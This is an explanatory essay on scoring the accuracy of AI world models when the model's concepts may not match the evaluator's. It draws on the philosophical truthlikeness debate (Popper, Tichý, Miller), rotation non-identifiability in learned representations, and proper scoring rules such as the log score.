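# Measuring the accuracy of an AI system's world model without a fixed reference vocabulary

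## What a world model is and why its vocabulary matters for scoring it

A world model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict what happens in its environment. A robot vacuum cleaner that slows down before it hits the sofa relies on one, and a language model that can continue a half-finished chess game with legal moves has something similar. Researchers use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together among the things called world models, and adds that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, may implicitly contain one.

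Anyone who depends on such a system will want to know how accurate its world model is. Scoring the model against a list of facts works only if both use the same concepts. Systems that learn from data form their own concepts, which may match human ones badly. Researchers have proposed several measures that cope with this mismatch, but each still requires the evaluator to choose a vocabulary, sensors or tasks beforehand.

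An observable is a quantity that both the system and the evaluator can record, such as a camera pixel, a word of text or a move in a game. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody records directly but that a model uses to explain observables. For example, a robot vacuum's software might use the robot's position on a floor plan to explain its camera images. A model's ontology is the vocabulary of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world. The ontology of a programmer's floor plan includes walls, doors and chair legs, while that of a trained network may consist of a few hundred unnamed numbers.

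Zhu distinguishes a model's latent variables from the state of the environment, which is everything about the past that affects what can happen next. The system computes its latent variables from its own history of observations and actions, and they may not match the state one to one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a blocked camera cannot store its true position. At best, it stores a probability distribution over its possible positions.

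### Inside the network or written out

Language models learn mainly by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or word fragments), and training raises the probability of the one that follows. Developers often then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Neither step requires anyone to install a world model by hand. If the network has one, it lies in the activations, the numbers that the network's units compute while processing an input.

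*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition. An observation function α turns a world W into input data, as a camera does, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model M if some simple function g, applied to the activations, gives the same answer as some simple description φ applied directly to the world, that is, if φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. For the vacuum cleaner, M is the robot's place on the floor plan, and the network contains M if a simple function, such as a linear formula, can compute that place from the activations.

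If g did not have to be simple, every network would satisfy this definition, because one could pick an arbitrary g and call its output M. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which functions count as simple. For φ, the usual standard is that a person can understand the description, which Li and colleagues admit is vague. They also consider only a network's internals. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. The table does qualify under the broader definition, which counts anything that yields predictions, though it is useless for any other game.

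A system can also write its world model down as code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a growing practice in which a language model writes a program that makes the predictions. One such system translates the rules of a game from ordinary English into Python code that a planner can search through. People can inspect, rerun and check the code. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) explains that once the program reproduces the declared rules exactly, any remaining error is in the specification or in perception, the step that connects camera images to the program's symbols. Perception again depends on vocabulary, because something has to determine which pixels count as what the program calls a cup.

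*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) instead distinguishes explicit models, which simulate the environment forward, from implicit models, whose knowledge is in learned representations with no separate simulator. The two distinctions don't always match, because a simulator may itself be a neural network, which is about as hard to read as any other network.

### One position, two vocabularies

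Suppose a cup stands on a table at x = 3, y = 1, and a model stores its position as the sum and difference of the coordinates, x + y = 4 and x − y = 2. This loses no information, because half the total of the two stored numbers gives x and half their difference gives y. Now suppose the model stores 6 instead of 4 for the sum. An evaluator who scores x and y will calculate x = 4 and y = 2 and count two errors, while an evaluator who scores the sum and difference will count one. The error count depends on which variables the evaluator scores, even though the model and the cup are the same. Philosophers have argued that this problem applies to closeness to the truth in general.

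Trained networks also produce encodings of this sort. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains a network to give similar internal codes to related views of a scene, such as successive video frames, while keeping the codes as a whole in a Gaussian cloud, a bell-shaped spread that is equal in every direction. The paper assumes a world whose latent variables z are independent and Gaussian, and drift at random from one view to the next. It proves that the best possible network then computes Qz, the true variables changed by an unknown rotation or reflection Q. Training cannot remove Q, because the cloud looks the same from every angle. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two latent variables recoded as their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which is the cup example with a change of scale. *On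 the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for systems that also act. Under its conditions, they too recover the latent state only up to a rotation or reflection.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Klindt and colleagues show that planning in the rotated variables gives the same plan at the same cost as planning in the true ones, provided rotation doesn't change the cost, which in effect means that the cost depends only on how far the latent state is from zero. Many real goals don't meet this condition. Zheng and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left and keep a nearby knife still. If one stored number mixes the cup's position with the knife's, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

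A representation can score worse without becoming less useful. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of scores for how cleanly a representation separates the factors behind the data, describes a thought experiment in which each factor has its own variable and someone then rotates the whole representation. The factors stay as independent as before, but the representation scores lower on the existing metrics because its axes no longer line up with the evaluator's.

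Zheng and colleagues undo the rotation by choosing the orientation in which the latent variables have the fewest links to observed variables. They prove that this recovers the individual latents, up to their order and sign, if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables and a technical condition rules out cancellations. The method needs no labels, but it still depends on a choice of vocabulary, now for the observed variables instead of the latent ones. If the pixels are thoroughly mixed, every latent may affect all of the resulting variables, and the latents then no longer differ in which variables they affect.

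### Where the question arose in AI safety

People working on AI safety first met this difficulty as a problem about goals. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, asks how to keep a system's goal tied to the world when the system's concepts may change. Its example is an agent given the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible. The programmers can describe diamond as carbon whose atoms each bond to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon ultimately consists of or where to look for it in the agent's model.

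The entry discusses AIXI, an idealised agent with vast computing power that considers every program that could be producing its sensor data. Each program's output has a known meaning, because it predicts the bits arriving from a webcam. The inside of the program is a black box, with no general rule for getting from its contents to a number of diamonds. Restricting the agent to programs that describe universes made of classical atoms, with carbon labelled as type 6, would make it possible to count the labels, but they could refer to the wrong things because the real universe runs on quantum physics. The simplest such program that fits the data would describe a gigantic computer made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. This is a problem for scoring world models,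 because the agent's model could predict the webcam perfectly while its variable for carbon refers to nothing that exists.

According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably change how it represents diamonds long before it discovered new physics, because it would find a more efficient way to compute with them. Carrying a concept over to the new representation can also require a judgement. An agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether a carbon atom with two extra neutrons still counts as carbon, and an evaluator whose answer key has a single entry for "carbon" has to make the same decision.

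A commenter on the entry objects that the problem is an artefact of the example. "Make diamonds" is so simple that people are tempted to write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which nobody would try with a realistic goal. A system that learned from perception what a word refers to could use the same mechanism to relearn it under a new physics. This seems a fair criticism of the example as a guide to building agents, although the commenter grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world. The objection helps an evaluator less, because the evaluator is outside the system and must either find the relevant variable or trust the system's reports. Research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses this difficulty.

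More recently, researchers have proposed safety proofs that depend on the accuracy of a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping an AI system with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of failure. The proof holds relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Even a flawless proof can therefore give a weak guarantee, and calculating the guarantee's strength requires measuring ε.

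The specification also has to use the model's terms, so a rule against harming people needs a world model that includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give. Trained black-box simulators rank near the bottom. Learned causal models rank higher, and developers test these by checking whether they give enough credence to human scientists' models. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher still, followed by models formally verified against the laws of physics. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. The proposal needs more than this, because an accurate model might exist only in the AI's own ontology, where nobody can state the rule about people. They also concede that for human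 behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The proposal has funding from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports work on a language and platform for maintaining formal world models and checking proofs about them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is also putting £22 million into eight projects on whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. A system with an accurate world model could still fail in other ways. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can each lead to unsafe decisions.

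### Ontology-relative and ontology-free measures

An ontology-relative measure scores a model by mapping its concepts onto a reference vocabulary the evaluator chooses. Scoring the model on the cup's x and y is an example. An ontology-free measure gives the same score when someone renames or recodes the model's internal concepts, though it may still depend on which observables or tasks the evaluator picked.

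The standard ontology-free scores compare probabilities. Suppose a camera pointed at a traffic light reads red half the time, amber a quarter and green a quarter. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how unpredictable the reading is to someone who knows these true probabilities p. Here it is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that swaps red and green gives probabilities q of a quarter for red, a quarter for amber and a half for green. Its log score on a reading is log₂ of the probability it gave that reading, so higher is better. On average the model scores −1.75, while someone using the true probabilities scores −1.5. The gap of 0.25 bits is the KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the expected log score lost by predicting with q instead of p. It is zero only when p and q are the same.

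The calculation doesn't use the model's internal representation, so a model that stores sums and differences gets the same score as one that stores coordinates if they give the same probabilities. The score still depends heavily on the observable. With a camera that cannot distinguish red from green, the model assigns probability three quarters to "red or green" and one quarter to amber. These match the true probabilities, so its KL divergence falls to zero even though the model has not changed.

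A good score of this kind also does not determine a model's internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it considers, that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. Two such models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have very different representations.

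Predictions are only one source of evidence. An evaluator can look at any of the following:

- the probabilities that a model gives to observations, set against what then happens;
- which histories the model treats as the same situation, judging by the continuations it allows after each;
- the rule a model adopts after a few new examples that leave many rules open;
- what a system does when someone changes its environment;
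- a network's activations, read with a probe, which is a small predictor trained to recover a named quantity from them;
- the concepts of other models, and whether some function translates one model's variables into another's;
- the programs and equations a system writes out, and its answers to questions about facts that no sensor recorded.

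## The philosophical argument that closeness to the truth depends on vocabulary

Philosophers of science encountered the problem of the cup decades ago, when they tried to compare scientific theories. Most past theories have turned out to be false, and current ones probably contain errors too. Anyone who thinks science makes progress therefore has to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. For example, the solar system has eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both false counts, but "nine" is much closer to the truth. Philosophers call closeness to the truth verisimilitude, or truthlikeness.

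### Popper's definition

The philosopher Karl Popper made the first serious attempt to define closeness to the truth in the 1960s. He called a theory's true logical consequences its truth content and its false ones its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content. "More" means that A has all of B's true consequences and some others, so the definition doesn't require counting consequences.

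In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Suppose, for example, that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A it is cold, rainy and windy, and according to theory B it is cold, dry and still. A looks closer to the truth because it is right about the rain and the wind.

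A has true consequences that B lacks, such as "it is rainy". But A also has the false consequence "it is cold", so it entails "it is rainy and cold", which is false and which B doesn't entail. The same argument works for any pair of false theories. If A entails a truth a that B does not, and f is any falsehood that A entails, then "a and f" is a falsehood that follows from A and not from B.

A also cannot count as closer to the truth than B by having fewer false consequences. B entails the falsehood "it is dry", which A does not. But B also entails "if it is cold, then it is dry", because B entails that it is dry. Logicians count such a sentence as true whenever its first half is false, as it is here. A does not entail this sentence, since A already entails that it is cold and would then have to entail that it is dry. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks. Smith (1984), who also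 credits John Harris with the result, writes in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* that on Popper's definition, a theory can be closer to the truth than another only if it contains no false sentences.

Popper was tempted to compare theories by their truth content alone, ignoring their falsity content. By that measure, strengthening a false theory with any other claim, however silly, brings it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

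Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's original definition as a Pareto criterion, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This reading seems reasonable, but it provides no way to weigh one error against another, so an evaluator comparing two flawed models needs a further standard.

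### Counting errors

Tichý proposed such a standard in the same 1974 paper, counting how many of the basic facts a theory gets wrong. The basic facts here are whether it is hot, rainy and windy. A has one error and B has three. The three yes-or-no facts allow eight possible states of the weather, which we can picture as the corners of a cube. The number of errors is the number of edges on the shortest path from the theory's corner to the true one.

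A theory that leaves something open allows several states, so scoring it requires an extra rule. One option is to average the errors over those states. "Hot and rainy" allows a windy state with no errors and a still one with one error, which averages 0.5. An empty theory, which rules nothing out, averages 1.5. The false theory "hot, rainy and still" has one error, so it counts as closer to the truth than the empty theory, which was impossible under Popper's definition.

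The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) compares averaging with a rule proposed by the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, which takes the midpoint between the total errors of all the allowed states and the errors of the best allowed state. The two rules can rank theories differently. "Cold and dry" averages 2.5 errors and "cold, dry and still" has 3, so the vaguer theory counts as closer to the truth under averaging. Under Niiniluoto's rule they score 3.5 and 3, so the more specific theory counts as closer. An evaluator therefore has to decide how heavily to penalise a model for what it leaves open, even within a single vocabulary.

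Miller's objection to counting errors applies even to theories that settle every question. We can call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary can describe the same eight states. The table adds a theory C, according to which it is cold, dry and windy.

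| | Hot, rainy, windy | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| C | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

According to A, it is cold, rainy and windy, so the heat matches neither the rain nor the wind, and A gets all three of the new facts wrong. According to B, heat, rain and wind are all absent, so the heat matches both the rain and the wind, and B is wrong only about the heat. A is therefore closer to the truth than B in the old vocabulary but further from it in the new one.

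Logic alone does not show which words are the basic ones. In the old vocabulary, "Minnesotan" is a compound that means "hot if and only if rainy". Someone who grew up with the new words could equally call "rainy" a compound, because the weather is rainy if and only if "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false. "Windy" has a matching definition in terms of "hot" and "Arizonan".

### The same reversal with numbers

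In 1975 Miller extended the argument to theories that predict quantities. In *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Fitelson (2011) works through an example in which two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, predict the values of two quantities, such as the velocities u and v of two objects.

| | u | v | p = v − 2u | q = 2v − 3u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H₁ | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
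| H₂ | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |

H₂ is closer to the truth on both velocities, u and v, but H₁ is closer on both of the new quantities, p and q. The definitions are again symmetrical, because u = q − 2p and v = 2q − 3p. A rotation of the kind that trained networks introduce could not reverse which hypothesis is closer in straight-line distance, because rotation preserves distances. Miller's formulas can, because they also stretch the space.

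Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, proposes to remove the reversal by accounting for the errors and uncertainties in observations and predictions. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical formula, illustrates how this can help. Suppose an instrument measures u and v with independent errors of about 0.1. Dividing each hypothesis's misses by 0.1, squaring the results and adding them gives 7.3 for H₁ and 1.0 for H₂. The instrument's errors are larger and strongly correlated in terms of p and q, but the formula allows for this and again gives 7.3 and 1.0.

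The ranking is now the same whichever pair of quantities is used, but it depends on the instrument. If the instrument's errors were instead independent in p and q, again of about 0.1, H₁ would score about 0.6 and H₂ would score 13. The evaluator therefore still has to decide which instrument's errors set the scale, though no longer which pair of quantities to use.

### Can anything favour one vocabulary?

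Most people feel that being rainy is a real feature of the weather and that being Minnesotan is a contrived one. Some philosophers defend this by holding that certain properties are more natural than others, or that they "carve reality at the joints". David Lewis used the idea widely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits versions of it to David Armstrong, Michael Tooley and George Bealer. Armstrong held that developed science has to discover which properties are natural, so the best candidates would be the basic properties of fundamental physics, such as mass.

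Hot and rainy are not fundamental terms either. Lewis held that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in fundamental terms. Rainy would presumably count as more natural than Minnesotan, since defining Minnesotan seems to require defining both heat and rain. But nobody has written out such definitions for the weather, and an evaluator scoring a household robot's model of a kitchen can't wait for someone to write them for kitchens.

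The choice of vocabulary also affects what we can conclude from evidence. Suppose all we know is that it is raining. A and C disagree only about the rain, so in the ordinary vocabulary A has one error fewer than C, whatever the rest of the weather is like. This doesn't follow in Miller's vocabulary, where A has three errors and C has two if it is hot, rainy and windy. Someone who doesn't know which vocabulary is the natural one therefore can't tell from the rain which theory is closer to the truth. The encyclopedia's answer is that there may be evidence of naturalness too, for example if some properties enter into causal relations and others don't. One could then weight each vocabulary by the probability that it is the natural one. Researchers studying natural latents are looking for a statistical criterion with a similar purpose. The drawback is that the score then depends on a further theory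 about which properties are real.

Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, tries to do without any such theory. He accepts Miller's result for quantitative theories and compares these theories by whether they count as knowledge, which he takes to depend mainly on whether the measurements behind them are sound. Britton, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, replies that this cannot avoid the metaphysics, and that a solution needs an account of when properties are identical. Barnes's proposal is also poorly suited to scoring world models, because users want to know how large a model's errors are, and sound measurements can still lead to a model with serious errors.

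Niiniluoto concedes more to Miller. He holds that closeness to the truth is always relative to an inquirer's interests, which determine the vocabulary. A farmer who asks about rain and wind has a good reason to count errors in those terms. This is the easiest reply to put into practice, but it lets two evaluators with different interests rank the same models in opposite orders without either being mistaken. According to the encyclopedia, a language-relative notion might be useful, but it is doubtful that such a notion could support the realist's claim that science gets closer to the truth.

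Appealing to interests works better when the interests are stated as costs. Suppose the farmer loses £1,000 of hay if it rains after a dry forecast, and nothing otherwise. Relying on A then costs nothing, while relying on B costs £1,000. A farmer who thought in terms of Minnesotan and Arizonan weather would lose the same hay, because the loss depends on the weather and on what the farmer does about it. The ranking therefore survives translation once the task and its costs are fixed. Different costs may change the ranking. If money depended only on whether heat and rain coincide, B would be the better guide.

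Tichý and, later, Graham Oddie rejected Miller's premise that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbouring corners of the cube, because they differ in one respect. Their supposed translations differ in all three respects, which makes them opposite corners. If a possibility's place among the others is part of its identity, at least one of the translations must be wrong, and Miller's reversal disappears.

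An awkward consequence of this reply is that two groups of forecasters could face the same weather with the same evidence, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it, with no way of comparing them. The encyclopedia notes that physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and momentum, and on this view the two versions might not be about the same possibilities. It concludes that a realist who wants to avoid this must hold that some vocabularies really are better than others, which leads back to naturalness. The problem is worse for an evaluator because, if the reply is correct, the variables a system has learned for itself might not translate into the evaluator's terms at all.

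### What stays the same in translation

Truth, falsity and entailment do not depend on the vocabulary. Theory A is false in both vocabularies, and "it is rainy" remains true when rewritten in terms of "hot" and "Minnesotan". Popper's definition uses only these, so it gives the same results in every vocabulary, but it does not rank A and B against each other.

Changing the vocabulary does not change probabilities either. A forecaster who gives "hot, rainy, windy" a probability of 0.3 must give the same 0.3 to "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan", so the log score on that outcome stays the same. The distance between a theory and the truth can also be defined as the total probability of the states that belong to one but not the other. If all eight states are equally likely, A and B are each ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼ from the truth. Miller's argument does not affect this distance because it does not depend on how alike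 two states are.

Fitelson shows that accuracy rankings of probabilities can still reverse if the probabilities are treated as estimates of numbers. He takes someone who gives a statement a probability of ½ and its denial ¼, although the two should add up to 1. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors, counting true as 1 and false as 0. By this score, ⅝ and ⅜ are more accurate than ½ and ¼ whether the statement is true or false. Fitelson then uses a non-linear formula to translate both pairs into estimates of two new quantities, and the original, incoherent pair becomes more accurate in both cases. The argument works only if anyone who estimates the old quantities is committed to the translated estimates of the new ones. He points out that this is not generally true if an estimate is an expected value. For example, the average of several squared numbers is usually not the square of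 their average. Log scores on outcomes avoid the problem because calculating them never requires translating an estimate.

### Newman's objection to scoring structure alone

Perhaps an evaluator could ignore what a model's variables stand for and compare only how they relate to each other. Bertrand Russell similarly argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can infer the structure of physical things we do not perceive, but nothing about their intrinsic qualities.

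*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) gives a precise definition of sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one-to-one so that a relation holds between members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For example, a washing machine cycles through four states: it fills, washes, rinses, spins and then fills again. A model with internal states 1, 2, 3 and 4, each leading to the next and the last leading back to the first, has the same structure, even though its states don't physically resemble the machine's.

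Letting the evaluator choose any relation at all causes a problem, because any four things then have the structure of the washing cycle under some relation. For example, the pairs (teaspoon, violin), (violin, number seven), (number seven, Eiffel Tower) and (Eiffel Tower, teaspoon) count as a relation on Russell's definition, and this relation has the same structure as the cycle. *Is Structure Not Enough* presents Newman's point that observation is then needed only to find out how many things there are.

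A network with four internal states would pass such a test even if it never left one state. The test becomes informative once the evaluator fixes the relation as "the state that the network enters next". Each state can then lead to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, and only six of them cycle through all four states.

Newman considered whether one could exclude artificial relations without knowing what the real one is. Calling a relation fictitious if it is only a list of pairs does not help. In his example, a list pairs an event named a with events named α, β and γ, and the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the same pairs without being a mere list. Anyone trying to exclude such relations must then separate important relations from trivial ones, which is impossible if all we know about a relation is which things it connects. Newman concluded that knowledge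 of structure needs at least one relation that we know directly, such as being close together in space and time. Lewis later used natural properties in a similar way to answer a related argument by Hilary Putnam, that a theory can be true under many unintended interpretations of its words.

The evaluator must also restrict the map that translates a network's variables into the evaluator's own, because an arbitrary map can make almost anything match. Even a fixed relation may not fully determine the match. For example, a four-state cycle looks the same from each of its states, so one can pair the model's states with the washing machine's in four ways. The structure doesn't show whether state 1 is filling or spinning, so the evaluator needs an observable, such as a reading from a water sensor.

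### Theories that make the same predictions

Fixing the observables does not completely remove the dependence on vocabulary either. *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) discusses a simple case that the philosopher W. V. Quine described in 1975, in which the words "electron" and "molecule" are swapped throughout a physical theory. The predictions stay the same because neither word appears in reports of observations, but the new text contradicts the original in what it says about "electrons". An evaluator with a fixed answer key would repeatedly mark the new text wrong.

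Quine thought that the two texts express the same theory, because a reader can turn one into the other by reinterpreting its predicates. Johannesson shows with an example that such a translation may work in only one direction. Suppose a theory consists of the claim that everything is P. Reading "x is P" as "x is identical to itself" turns the theory into a truth of logic, which is equivalent to a theory with no claims. No translation turns the empty theory back into the claim that everything is P. An evaluator who tests a map between two models in only one direction could therefore miss a difference between them.

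Quine also asked, but did not settle, whether every theory has a rival that makes the same predictions, contradicts it, and cannot be reconciled with it by any reinterpretation. Johannesson proves that such a rival exists for every consistent theory that posits infinitely many unobservable things and whose axioms a computer could list. The result holds under several definitions of "same predictions" and "same theory", but it always presupposes a division of the vocabulary into empirical and theoretical terms, because without one it makes no sense to ask whether two theories predict the same things.

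The theorem is about sets of axioms, so it does not apply directly to a trained network. But the diamond-making agent in Arbital's example faces a similar choice. Its webcam images fit both a quantum universe and a classical computer simulating one, and no score computed from the images alone could show which model is right about where the carbon is.

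## Scoring predictions of observations

An evaluator can score predictions of webcam images directly, even though the images may leave some questions about the world open. The system assigns a probability to each possible observation. After the actual observation comes in, a formula called a scoring rule turns the assigned probability into a score.

### Why the log score ranks models by KL divergence

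Under some scoring rules, forecasters do best by exaggerating. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent and a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. If she says 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 100 per cent, it is 0.7. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

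The log score is strictly proper. The forecaster averages −0.88 bits if she says 70 per cent, −1.10 if she says 90, and minus infinity if she says 100, since on some days it stays dry. In general, if p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the expected log score is

Σ p log₂ q = Σ p log₂ p − Σ p log₂(p/q) = −H(p) − D(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) is the same for every model, so the model with the higher expected score has the lower KL divergence. The divergence is minus the average of log₂(q/p). Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is Σ p(q/p) = Σ q = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the divergence cannot be negative.

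Evaluators rarely know the true probabilities, but they can estimate the difference between two models' KL divergences by averaging each model's log scores over many observations and subtracting. Estimating a single model's divergence also requires the entropy of the true distribution, H(p), so a low score on its own may mean either that the model is poor or that the world is unpredictable.

The evaluator still has to choose among proper rules. The Brier score from Fitelson's example is also strictly proper, but it can rank imperfect models differently from the log score. Suppose a building has a 1 per cent chance of fire, which one model puts at 0.01 per cent and another at 5 per cent. Compared with forecasting the true probability, the first model loses an average of 0.052 bits and the second 0.036, so the second ranks higher on the log score. The first ranks higher on the Brier score because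 its probability is closer to the true one in absolute terms. The log score suits an evaluator who worries about models that give almost no probability to something that later happens.

### Changing the scale of the observable

Many systems predict a single number instead of probabilities, and evaluators often score them by squared error, which can rank the same predictions differently depending on the measurement scale. Suppose a light sensor reads 4 units. A prediction of 1 has a squared error of 9 and a prediction of 8 has a squared error of 16, so the prediction of 1 scores better. Photographers measure light in stops, a base-2 logarithmic scale on which each extra stop doubles the light. In stops, the reading is 2 and the predictions are 0 and 3. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, so the prediction of 8 units now scores better.

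The log score avoids this reversal. For a continuous quantity, a model assigns a probability density q(x), the probability per unit near x. Under any smooth, invertible recoding y = f(x), a narrow interval of width dx around x becomes an interval of width |f′(x)|dx around y with the same probability, so the density becomes q(x)/|f′(x)|. The log score therefore changes by −log₂|f′(x)|. This change depends on the reading and the recoding but not on the model, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's. For several quantities at once, such as the pixels of an image, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) replaces f′, and the resulting term cancels in the same way.

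For example, suppose two models assign densities of 0.2 and 0.1 to the reading of 4 units. Converting to stops multiplies both densities by 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. The log scores rise from −2.32 and −3.32 to −0.85 and −1.85, and the first model leads by 1 bit on either scale. A single score for a continuous quantity means little unless one knows the units, but the difference between two models' scores is the same in any units.

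Squared error behaves differently because it amounts to a log score that assumes a bell curve of fixed width around each prediction m. Under that assumption, the log density at the reading x is a constant minus a multiple of (x − m)², so the two scores rank predictions identically. But a bell curve of fixed width in units of light no longer has that shape when converted to stops, so an evaluator who changes the scale and keeps using squared error attributes different probabilities to the same model. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the system for its own probabilities.

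### Merging outcomes

An invertible recoding preserves every distinction between observations, but a cheaper sensor may lose some. In the earlier traffic light example, two models could each predict the light's colour.

| | Red | Amber | Green | Bits lost | Bits lost if amber and green look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
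| Model B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0 |

A is clearly better with a colour camera, but with a camera that shows only whether the light is red, B is perfect and A still loses 0.03 bits.

The KL divergence over three colours is the sum of two parts. The first is the divergence for "red or not". The second is the probability of "not red" multiplied by the divergence for how "not red" divides into amber and green. All of A's loss is in the first part and all of B's is in the second. Merging amber and green removes the second part, which is never negative, so no model's divergence can increase. But the divergence can fall by different amounts for different models, so their ranking can change.

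Choosing the observables therefore means choosing a vocabulary. A pedestrian who crosses only when the cars have a red light may reasonably prefer B, while a driver needs to tell amber from green. Extra detail can also distort a comparison. A video model may lose far more bits on the exact movement of leaves than on whether a car stops, so its total score would mostly reflect the leaves. A model can also predict the next token almost perfectly while failing to represent part of the state. Tests of how it treats different histories can reveal this.

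### Marking predictions written in text

Text makes the choice of observable harder, because many sentences can report the same event. Researchers have recently studied this with agents, systems that choose actions, in text-based environments. An agent types "open drawer 1", for example, and the environment replies with a description of what happens. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines the distribution that a world model should approximate:

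P(o′ | s, a) = ∫ Ω(o′ | s′) T(ds′ | s, a).

T gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and Ω gives the probability of each observation o′ in the new state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the same idea in seven domains, including web search and calls to software tools, using a language model to predict the next observation from the history and the current action.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) points out that developers train world models to maximise likelihood, so likelihood should in principle work as a test. In practice, evaluators often ask the model for one predicted observation, then mark it right or wrong.

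The strictest scoring method is exact match, which requires the prediction to reproduce the environment's reply word for word. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to several environments, including ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. On ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 56.8 per cent of the replies without examples and 73.1 per cent after seeing three. GPT-5's score rose from 13.1 to 49.4 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on recorded sessions, reached 98.6 per cent.

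Li and colleagues conclude from the effect of three examples that language models adapt quickly to an environment's rules. But the examples also show the wording of the environment's replies, and the scores don't separate learning the rules from learning the wording. The researchers acknowledge the difficulty for another environment, TextWorld, where they treat exact match as a lower bound because several wordings can describe the same state. Exact match also ignores probabilities. If two models each output their most probable reply, one that gives the right reply a probability of 51 per cent gets the same score as one that gives it 99 per cent.

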